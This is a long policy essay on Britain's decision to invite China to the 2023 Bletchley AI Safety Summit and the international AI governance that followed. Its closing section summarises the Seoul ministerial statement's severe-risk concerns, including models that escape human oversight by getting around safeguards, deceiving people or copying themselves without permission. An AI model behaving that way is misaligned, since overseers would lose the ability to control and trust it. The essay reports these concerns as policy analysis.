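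If the two countries wanted to limit the models they build, they would need to check each other, and nobody had a system for that in 2023. Baker thought such checks might become feasible for models trained on large numbers of specialised chips. Governments would first need secure ways to inspect the chips without exposing companies' secrets, and should start with a limited inspection system that they could expand later. An agreement without such checks could fail badly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that some countries were able to violate the Biological Weapons Convention because it has no formal verification system.

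Secret data centres are a particular problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it had searched only for large ones. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors will have to find smaller facilities that look like ordinary buildings.

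Rivals can still cooperate usefully without inspections. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off without permission, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think similar reasons may make research on verifying AI agreements suitable for cooperation. Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had replaced weaker ones, which is a reason to start on AI verification before a complete system is possible.

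Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who had commented on Wu's speech, doubted that China would cooperate even on narrow problems. He told Henshall and Gordon that American diplomats had tried to keep shared concerns such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider rivalry, but complained that China kept using those issues to gain an advantage over the United States. Drexel thought this might change if Chinese leaders decided that the chip controls made it impossible to keep up. They might then support strict international safety rules to slow American companies. Such an agreement could still be useful, but China would have less reason to keep it once it caught up.

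### Bradford's trade-off

Before Cleverly confirmed the invitation, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in the Project Syndicate essay *Whose AI Revolution?* that a global approach without China would probably have a limited impact. But if China attended, she wrote, the summit could no longer address governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens, or other subjects on which democracies and China disagreed.

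Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall and Gordon that China was doing advanced research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, perhaps contrary to values it had endorsed in international agreements. This was a serious concern, and none of the roundtables Britain planned for the first day was specifically about state surveillance. But Britain had chosen to concentrate on frontier AI, so it might have left the subject out even if only democracies had attended. China's presence would have been a bigger drawback at a summit on AI and human rights.

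Bradford doubted that the summit would produce strong rules even without China. She expected mostly lofty statements and vague principles because governments differed so much in their values, interests and capabilities, as she wrote in the full essay, republished by the Taipei Times (2023) on 9 September. The United States, for example, relied on voluntary guidance for its companies, while the EU was finishing a binding law. If the democracies could not agree on much among themselves, Britain had less to lose by inviting China.

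In *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, the opinion writer Connor Horsfall accepted that China might not keep to what it agreed, but argued that Britain was still right to try to build consensus. His argument is reasonable for a declaration that reveals no secrets and requires no government to give anything up, since Britain would lose little if China ignored it. It would be a poor reason to sign an agreement under which Britain or its allies slowed their own AI development and trusted China to do the same.

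A year after the summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He urged David Lammy, foreign secretary in Britain's new Labour government, to discuss AI safety on his upcoming visit to Beijing. Singer thought it was one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests matched. OpenAI had recently found that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Singer argued that no government wants terrorists to have that kind of help, whichever country builds the model.

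He recommended three projects from a statement by leading Western and Chinese scientists:

- agreements on how safety authorities would contact each other in an emergency, with minimum preparations in each country
- a framework for halting work on models that reach certain levels of risk
- funding for independent research on how to check developers' safety tests

Singer thought these projects were unlikely to improve China's military capabilities or reveal what Western governments knew. He was more cautious about technical exchanges, even on safety, and wanted British officials to examine each one in case it helped China build better AI.

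## The case for keeping China out

Some critics of the invitation wanted no Chinese officials at Bletchley Park. Others accepted China's attendance but worried about what its officials might learn there, or how Beijing might use the occasion. A smaller meeting on the second day could reassure only the latter group.

Bob Seely, a Conservative on the House of Commons foreign affairs committee, had pushed for a tougher policy on China but called the invitation "broadly good news", according to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023). He saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but did not want to exclude it before the conversation had started.

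### Truss and Duncan Smith

Truss's letter to Sunak became public on 26 October, the day he defended the invitation in his speech on AI. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes much of it. Truss wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome a state that had used technology to help oppress millions of people. She argued that Beijing, unlike the West, saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that no reasonable person expected China, with its "cavalier attitude to international law", to keep to anything agreed at the summit.

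Her description of Beijing's attitude was largely fair, since China had written its AI rules mainly to control what people read and watch. But Western governments also treated AI as a matter of national security, as the American chip controls showed. A government that wants tight control over its society also has reason to fear an AI model that nobody controls. The difference in attitudes would have made it very hard to agree on privacy or free speech, but it did not rule out agreement on frontier AI. Her doubts about compliance mattered less because the declaration required nobody to give anything up.

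Truss also cited as a precedent the government's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G mobile networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her as writing that this was "the correct call then" and "should have informed decisions about invitations". The example was awkward for the government because Dowden had made that decision as digital secretary.

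The comparison with Huawei applies to only part of the summit. Equipment stays in a phone network for years, and a government with power over its maker might use it to spy or to cut off service. An official visiting a conference has no such access. Shared methods for testing AI models are more like that equipment, because governments would come to depend on them and a hostile participant could learn the methods' weaknesses. The precedent is therefore a better argument for leaving China out of the testing agreement, as Britain did, than for withdrawing the invitation.

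Critics could also cite the government's own warnings about China, some of which Chatham House collected before the summit. A recent review of foreign and security policy had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain and its allies had blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. In 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had made an unprecedented joint appearance to warn about China. But the same review also allowed for "open, constructive and predictable relations". Ministers and their critics mostly agreed that China was dangerous, but disagreed about whether that was a reason to avoid it or to talk to it.

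Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, opposed China's attendance in an interview on 11 September, before the government confirmed the invitation (Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023)). He told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK. He said the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

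However, he told PoliticsHome that he had no "problem" with talking to China as long as Britain did so "from a position of strength". He wanted Britain to demand that China stop its hostile activities, and to act against those activities if China refused. On that view, an unconditional invitation looked like a reward. But Britain could have used the invitation as leverage only if China badly wanted to come. China seemed willing to withdraw until days before the summit, and its absence would probably have hurt Sunak more than Xi.

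### The question about national security

Ministers had acknowledged the security problem as early as 26 June, when Camrose told the House of Lords that he did not envisage excluding China from talks on frontier risks, but that Britain had to take "full cognisance of the associated risks" (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

On 19 September, the day Cleverly confirmed the invitation, a member of Parliament asked the science department what assessment it had made of the effect on national security. According to the UK Parliament record, Paul Scully, a junior minister, replied on 17 October that Britain would protect its institutions and infrastructure, "align with partners" and engage with China where that was in the national interest. He said the government had decided that the invitation was in the national interest. He did not describe any assessment or say whether officials had made one.

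When asked whether it had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genetics company, or businesses connected with it, the department replied that it had "actively considered national security" in choosing about 100 participants, according to Parallel Parliament. It did not explain how. BGI was not among the Chinese organisations on the final list.

Reuters reported that some MPs doubted China belonged in meetings about sensitive technology. The risk of leaking secrets on the first day was small, because no sensible company would reveal model weights or secret test results in front of its competitors. The UK government also published summaries of the first day's roundtables that same day, so China could have read the main points without attending. There is no sign that China obtained any company's model secrets through the summit.

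### Speaking freely in front of a rival

The one participant at the GovAI workshop who opposed inviting China thought its presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim described three possible drawbacks: other governments and organisations might be less keen to take part, those at the summit might disagree more, and they might avoid some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room.

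Researchers and government officials would probably say little in front of Chinese officials that they had not already published. A researcher who explains how users got past a model's safeguards may also be teaching the audience how to do it. An official who admits that an agency cannot detect a certain kind of cyberattack tells a rival which kind to use.

Garfinkel and Heim expected side meetings to reduce the problem. Britain went further by adding a separate session to the official programme, where the governments and companies that agreed on testing could talk without China. This was a good solution for the most sensitive work, but it could not make people more candid at the first day's roundtables.

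There is less evidence that China's presence discouraged others from coming. In September, McBride (2023), a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* that China's inclusion had played a role in Biden's probable absence. He thought this absence would weaken the summit because so many of the important companies were American. Biden did stay away, but McBride gave no evidence about the president's reasons. Vice President Kamala Harris came instead, and the United States joined both agreements.

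### What a larger group can agree on

Because every participant had to accept the summit's conclusions, China could have kept whole subjects out of them. Bradford had expected this to happen with state surveillance. Darren Jones, the Labour MP who wanted China to attend, conceded that tension between Washington and Beijing would keep military AI "off the agenda", UKTN reported. None of the summit's roundtables was specifically about military AI.

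*China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, published on the investment firm blog Air Street Press, made a sharper version of this argument. It argued that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, and that doing so was a particularly bad idea when they had yet to agree on many of the issues themselves.

Bradford's doubt that democracies could agree on much supports the invitation, but their disagreement can also be a reason to keep China out. If the democracies needed only a little more time, Britain should have let them reach agreement before inviting China. In 2023, however, they had just finished the G7's code of conduct, which covered what they could readily agree on, and were still far apart on binding law. Another meeting of the same governments would probably have added little.

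The separate session on testing dealt with part of the problem, because China had no part in the testing statement and so could not weaken it. But the governments that did take part made cautious promises with no penalties, so China cannot have been the main obstacle to a stronger agreement on testing. They also did not use its absence to add commitments on surveillance or military AI.

A similar argument arose when France considered inviting Xi to the 2026 G7 summit. Jiji Press's *Japan Wary of Potential G-7 Summit Invite to China* (2025) reports that Japan feared an invitation would damage the group's unity. UNB's *China’s absence from G7 raises questions as leaders meet in France* reports that China was absent when the leaders met. Japan had a stronger case than the critics of Bletchley, because shared values are part of the G7's purpose, while Britain had chosen its guests largely for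 their importance to AI.

### Recognition for a government that uses AI for surveillance

An invitation can also help a government's reputation. At Bletchley, a Chinese minister could speak about safe and responsible AI beside an American cabinet member while his government used AI to watch its own citizens. When others criticised its record, Beijing could cite its participation in the summit.

Chinese media were already using the invitation this way before the summit. A column on the news site Dahe.cn (2023) argued on 31 October that nobody could fault Britain for inviting China, because Chinese institutions published so much AI research. It also dismissed as "groundless" Duncan Smith's claim that China used AI for surveillance.

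Supporters of the invitation mostly accepted the criticism of China's record. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, wrote of the "horrific misuse of surveillance technology" in China. He still thought that no set of rules could be called global without Beijing's signature. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, argued that the conversation had to include countries with which Britain had "profound differences", according to PoliticsHome. China was already a permanent member of the UN Security Council and had supported the G20's AI principles, so one more conference added little to its standing.

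Still, the two-day format did much more to protect candid discussion than to limit the recognition China gained. Keeping a rival out of private meetings protects sensitive talks, but a host that wants to avoid lending it prestige should keep it off the public stage. Britain gave Wu a prominent place at the opening session, though no part in the next day's public events. Leaving him out of the group photograph limited the publicity slightly, but China's name was already on the Declaration. A quiet meeting of officials would have given Beijing less prestige, although it would also have denied Sunak the public agreement he wanted.

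### Playing for time and linking disputes

On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that this was surprising, because Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands. He suspected that the academics had cleared the paper with officials. He said that official approval might reflect real concern, but that joining the safety discussion might also help Beijing in other ways, at the very least by buying time to develop its own AI.

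Talks would give China time to catch up only if they slowed its competitors. That could happen if American companies postponed a model during negotiations, or if Washington delayed new export controls to avoid disrupting the talks. Bletchley caused neither delay. Washington had already tightened its controls, and the testing statement did not require any company to pause development. Beijing could not hold up the work on testing either, because the group doing it did not need China's agreement. The danger would be greater in long negotiations over limits on AI development, in which one side might stop building while the other caught up.

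Drexel's complaint that China puts its wider rivalry with America ahead of shared problems is harder to answer. If one country wants cooperation more than the other, the less eager one can ask for something in return or walk away over an unrelated quarrel. In August 2022, for example, China suspended climate talks with the United States to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China could use the same tactic in a forum on AI safety, especially if the other members could do nothing without it.

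AI is also at the centre of the rivalry. Drexel himself said that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China, particularly over AI. Chinese officials could reasonably reply that the United States was asking them to cooperate on the safety of a technology it was trying to keep from them. China attended the summit and endorsed the Declaration despite the new controls, so the dispute did not prevent cooperation that time. But endorsing the Declaration required little of China, so it is weak evidence of what China would do if cooperation required sacrifice.

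The second-day format limited this problem but did not solve it. A quarrel with China would not have stopped the other governments from working on testing, but they could not get China's help with a shared danger by meeting without it.

### What exclusion would have achieved

Martin's main reply to the critics was that keeping China out of global discussions would not stop or slow its development of AI. Garfinkel and Heim thought even export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models. Exclusion would have given Britain no influence over what Alibaba or Baidu built and removed one chance to talk to the officials who regulated them.

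This is a good argument against the view that excluding China would make Britain safer from Chinese AI. It does not address Truss's moral objection, because a government can refuse to honour another without expecting to change its behaviour. The same argument applies to inviting China, which gave Britain no power over Chinese developers either.

China could also influence how other countries govern AI without a place at British meetings. Seely predicted a contest between open and closed societies for "countries in the middle", including India and the states of the Middle East and South America. In July 2026, Xi said that China would work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Observers viewed it as a rival to American-led efforts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*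 (2026). Such a rival formed even though Britain had invited China to Bletchley, and leaving China out would not have prevented it.

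## China's case for taking part as an equal

British supporters and opponents of the invitation mostly argued about how China's presence would affect Britain and its allies. Chinese officials, state media and scholars cared more about who had designed the summit. In their view, admitting China to some of the sessions still left it a guest at other countries' meeting, with little chance to shape the rules and little reason to treat them as its own.

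### Eleven proposals

China set out its case in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #4*, called it the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on governing AI internationally.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals, several of which Western governments could also have made. It calls for developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, keep it under human control and avoid discrimination. It also calls for governments to protect personal data and work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing the technology.

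China wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". In Chinese diplomacy, "social system" mainly refers to the difference between socialist and capitalist states. One-party rule would therefore be no reason to exclude a country, although Britain's phrase "like-minded" implied that it could be.

China also opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase clearly refers to the American chip controls, probably the original 2022 version, since the US had tightened them only a day earlier.

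Chinese commentators later cited the initiative's objection to exclusive groups to criticize the second day at Bletchley. But the objection covers only groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The governments that agreed on testing did not stop China from building AI, while American chip export controls made that harder. The objection therefore applies better to those controls than to Britain's choice of who took part in the second day.

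China wanted countries to decide by consensus, with "full respect" for differences in their policies. Consensus would let China block a rule it disliked, but it would give every other government in a universal forum the same power.

China also supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. Concordia AI found it unclear what kind of institution China would accept, but expected Beijing to seek a strong place in it for developing countries.

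### Wu's speech and the Declaration

Wu gave a shortened version of the initiative at the opening session on 1 November. Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he said countries had equal rights to AI "regardless of their size and scale". The official translation of that sentence did not include the initiative's words about social systems. His defence of open release also came from the initiative, which calls on countries to share their knowledge of AI.

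Wu wanted a system for testing AI based on its level of risk and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster. Xinhua reported that his delegation hoped for an international mechanism with "universal participation", which would include far more countries than the 28 at Bletchley.

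Much of this matched the Declaration. Wu favoured a "people-centred" approach, and in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) the governments agreed that AI should be "human-centric". They also resolved to sustain an "inclusive global dialogue", close to what China had requested. After the summit, the China Daily editorial *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023) argued that the initiative and the Declaration were similar in spirit.

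The Declaration and the initiative are similar in their general aims but less so on rights. In the Declaration, governments welcomed efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms". The initiative refers instead to "the rights and interests of humanity" and does not mention human rights. China still endorsed the Declaration's wording, as it had endorsed the G20's.

The Declaration does not mention chips or export controls. Wu did not mention them either in the passages that Reuters and Xinhua reported, apart from the claim to equal rights, which Drexel read as an allusion to the controls. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which summarized the initiative on the day Xi announced it, also left out its complaint about supply chains. China's ambassador in London omitted the complaint too when he explained the initiative to British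 readers (Zheng, 2023, *We will work with global community on AI*).

Chinese officials probably wanted to look cooperative at the summit. A direct attack on the chip controls, with Raimondo on the same stage, could easily have become the day's main news.

Those making China's case described the country differently depending on what they wanted. CGTN (2023) reported that China was taking part in the summit as "a developing country". Ten days later, Zheng called it "an advanced AI power" in The Times. Both descriptions were partly true. As a developing country, China could ask richer ones for better access to AI, and as an advanced power it could also ask for a place among the few governments that set the rules.

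### Reactions to the "like-minded" session

Chinese officials said little in public about Sunak's meeting of like-minded governments, and Zheng's article did not mention it. The criticism came from state media and the scholars they quoted. Their comments indicate what Beijing was willing to let people publish, but they are not official policy.

In its September editorial, China Daily called it "ludicrous" for Chinese delegates to wait for the decisions of "like-minded" countries when China was a leader in AI. The newspaper suspected that a club led by the United States would impose its own rules, and urged Britain to invite China as a full participant.

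Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, accused the like-minded countries of following an American strategy to form a "small circle" of core allies. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, published his remark on 31 October in *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), after press reports that Britain might bar China from half of the summit. On 2 November it printed nearly the same words in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), this time as a reaction to Dowden's interview. Qin had evidently made up his mind before Sunak's session, so his comment is evidence of Chinese suspicion but little evidence about the meeting itself.

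The Global Times editorial *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023) welcomed the summit as an opportunity for a wider discussion, whatever Britain's motives. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, told the newspaper that people would look back on the Bletchley Declaration as the origin of AI governance. He also thought China could speak for poorer countries and offer them a different model of regulation.

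In a more careful comment before the summit, Kankan News, which belongs to Shanghai's state broadcaster, asked whether the like-minded countries would discuss methods for the whole world or write a code of conduct for their own circle of friends. This was a fair question about the testing statement, because other countries might have to follow any resulting standards without having helped write them.

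Academic work on diplomacy gives China's complaint some support. Natorski, drawing on earlier research, lists non-discrimination among the features that distinguish multilateral diplomacy from coalitions of the willing. Sunak's session discriminated between the summit's guests. But most of them were outside the testing agreement, so admitting Wu to the session would have settled China's grievance and still left an exclusive group.

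Some critics outside China thought the summit was too narrow. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, expected it to appeal to only a few countries and pointed out that China was already discussing AI governance with developing countries.

### From the UN to Shanghai

China first took its programme to the UN. In 2024 it initiated a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI, and members adopted it by consensus. That September, China announced a plan to provide such help at a high-level meeting it held with Zambia during the General Assembly, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2024).

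China's offer of capacity-building matched what many governments wanted most. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. But that ranking also suggests that a universal forum might spend less time on the frontier risks that had led Britain to hold its summit.

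In July 2025 China proposed an organisation of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang put forward at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference also issued the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as a potential "international public good".

A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. Eight more signed later, most of them on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It is therefore outside the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day, he told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table"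 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

The 2026 conference was a much bigger diplomatic occasion than Bletchley. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, and that a vice-mayor of Shanghai called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI.

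Xi wanted a global framework based on consensus "at an early date", and told the conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which in practice means opposing government restrictions on civilian technology on security grounds. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and said China would set up centres for applying AI together with six regional groupings, including the African Union and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies).

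In the same speech, Xi recognised the "important role" of the UN. China's position had changed since 2023, when it supported UN talks on creating an institution. It had now founded one outside the UN, with its headquarters in Shanghai.

Chinese officials could reply that the UN was moving too slowly. The Geneva dialogue included all 193 member states, but some participants in a later expert discussion found it abstract, and its mandate covered only one more session. Britain had a similar reason for holding its 2023 summit without waiting for the UN.

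### Clubs that China leads

China criticises exclusive groups but works through groups of its own. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group whose leading members are China and Russia, issued a statement supporting the UN's "core role" in decisions on AI, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine countries whose leaders made the statement, but not India, the organisation's most populous member.

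WAICO is more open than the G7 because any state can join, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. A council of members makes decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. But countries that join late have to accept a founding agreement that others wrote, as they do with the OECD's recommendation. SESEC listed 37 members, none of them G7 or EU countries.

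WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. Most WAICO members have limited AI capabilities, so SESEC asks whether they will have real influence or end up adopting China-led standards. Chinese commentators had raised much the same doubt about the like-minded countries at Bletchley.

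Speakers at an expert discussion a week after the signing, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had no Western and few African participants. They were right about the West, but SESEC's list includes ten African founders, among them Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. The organisation was still settling its leadership, so it was early to judge its commitments.

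Meanwhile, the United States was building its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Some experts at the discussion feared that having two groups would lead governments to see AI governance as a contest between blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, so governments do not have to choose between them yet.

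### Who may inspect whose models

Equal status would not settle who may examine a company's models before it releases them, which is the hardest practical problem. The initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not specify who should review it.

Equal status could take several forms. Each government could test its own developers' models, which is roughly what the testing statement provided for and what China could do without joining. Or each could inspect the other country's models, so American officials would examine Alibaba's unreleased models and Chinese officials would examine OpenAI's. This would be perfectly equal, but neither government would be likely to allow it because inspectors could learn valuable secrets. A neutral international body might be easier to accept, but RCC does not list inspecting models among WAICO's main functions.

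The initiative's proposal on sovereignty helps a little. China wants companies that supply AI to other countries to obey those countries' laws, so a government could require tests before allowing in a foreign product. The government would still have no right to enter a laboratory in another country.

Open release, which Wu defended at Bletchley, lets anyone test a finished model without asking permission. But outsiders can start testing only after the release, when it is too late to recall every copy. According to the July discussion, Chinese companies were becoming less open under commercial pressure and releasing some models in stages.

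Even governments that agree on testing may look for different dangers. Concordia AI described a draft Chinese standard from October 2023 for testing generative AI services. Testers would ask a model 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers would have to pass. They would look for 31 kinds of problem, including discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and content that violates "socialist core values". The draft did not focus on frontier risks, so a British tester could learn little from a pass about whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. Concordia AI thought regulators could later extend the draft's methods to frontier risks.

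### Pacing and the chip controls

China's argument is more persuasive when others ask it to restrain its AI development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, Amodei warned in the essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

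Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. He called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He rejected Amodei's proposal as a package, but in the remarks that Xinhua and the Associated Press reported, he did not discuss whether China might slow down on other terms. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

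Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing was concerned about what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States sought it while restricting China's access to computing power. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. If both countries agreed to slow down while the US restrictions remained, China could reasonably see the agreement as a promise to stay behind.

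Amodei's two proposals are consistent if the aim is to slow AI down while keeping democracies ahead, but the second gives China a strong reason to refuse the first. Washington could make a slowdown more attractive to China by offering to relax some controls, though it would then give up part of the lead Amodei wanted to protect.

The objection is weaker for narrower kinds of cooperation. Two governments can warn each other about a dangerous capability, or compare methods of testing for it, without either accepting a permanent disadvantage. Beijing may still see a request for such help as one-sided when it comes from a government that is withholding chips. In April 2026, after American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories, Guo urged the United States to stop "technological coercion" (Xinhua, 2026, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*). A year earlier, Fu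 Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had complained that some countries were trying to close platforms for collaboration just when the world needed them (Fu, 2025, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*).

In a commentary for Singapore's Straits Times, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) wrote that Beijing wanted an equal seat where countries set standards for AI. Britain could have offered China such a seat in its own meetings, but could not have lifted American chip controls.

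## Did the invitation produce agreement on frontier risks?

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 as a guest at a meeting that Britain had designed, and Sunak treated the endorsement as proof that the invitation had worked. Chinese regulators now plan for the possibility that people could lose control of AI, but there is much less evidence that Bletchley led them to do so.

### What the governments agreed

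In the Declaration, as published by the UK government, the governments warned that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also thought frontier AI could make disinformation worse.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative had covered human control and misuse by terrorists in more general terms than the Bletchley Declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, calls the Declaration the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China.

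The governments gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for making it safe, including by testing it. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could follow the Declaration in full by testing its own models, without showing them to any government. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, overstates the text when it describes the Declaration as a call for developers to submit their frontier models for safety testing.

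Much of the wording lets governments make their own choices. The phrase "as appropriate" appears three times and "where appropriate" twice. Two passages allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", one on how countries classify risks and the other on their policies. The main promise on frontier risk is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", so a government could decide that no action was appropriate.

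By signing the Declaration, China agreed to help build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop its own policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. It did not promise to test models before their release, let outsiders examine them, define an unacceptable level of danger or slow development. The United States and Britain did not promise those things in the Declaration either, although both joined a separate statement on testing the next day.

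The governments that signed the Declaration agreed that frontier risks were real and needed urgent study, but they did not agree on how likely a catastrophe was or what would make a model too dangerous to release. In its summary of the summit, the UK government called the Declaration a landmark that recognised "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI".

### Endorsements from Bletchley to Delhi

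The later summits were a chance to make this general agreement more exact, but China, the United States and Britain did not all endorse the same texts.

| Text | China | United States | United Kingdom | Content on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | No, not invited to the session | Yes | Yes | Support for safety institutes and company commitments |
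| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No, but took part in the talks | Yes | Yes | Thresholds for severe risk, weapons, evasion of human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | Very little |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little, and voluntary |

Bletchley was the only summit where all three endorsed direct language about catastrophic harm, and none of them has renounced it. The UK government's list of endorsers, updated in February 2025, still included all 28 original countries, plus New Zealand, which had joined in October 2024. But a government can stay on the list without doing anything more, so the later summits are better evidence of whether the agreement was growing.

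### China's absence from the Seoul texts

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders issued a declaration on the first day, and ministers issued a statement on the second. China is not named in either document, for different reasons.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, the leaders met by video. According to CSIS, the hosts kept to the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) names the EU and the same ten countries that had agreed on testing at Bletchley. China could not have endorsed the text at a session it was not invited to, and it might not have wanted to, because the leaders also called for protecting democratic values and supported putting the G7's code of conduct into practice.

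China had an opportunity to endorse the ministers' statement. The official account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists China among the meeting's main participants. Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024) reports that China was involved in the talks but did not sign the statement.

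The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), issued at the AI Seoul Summit by 27 countries and the EU, went well beyond the Declaration in describing what could make a model a severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without suitable protections, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

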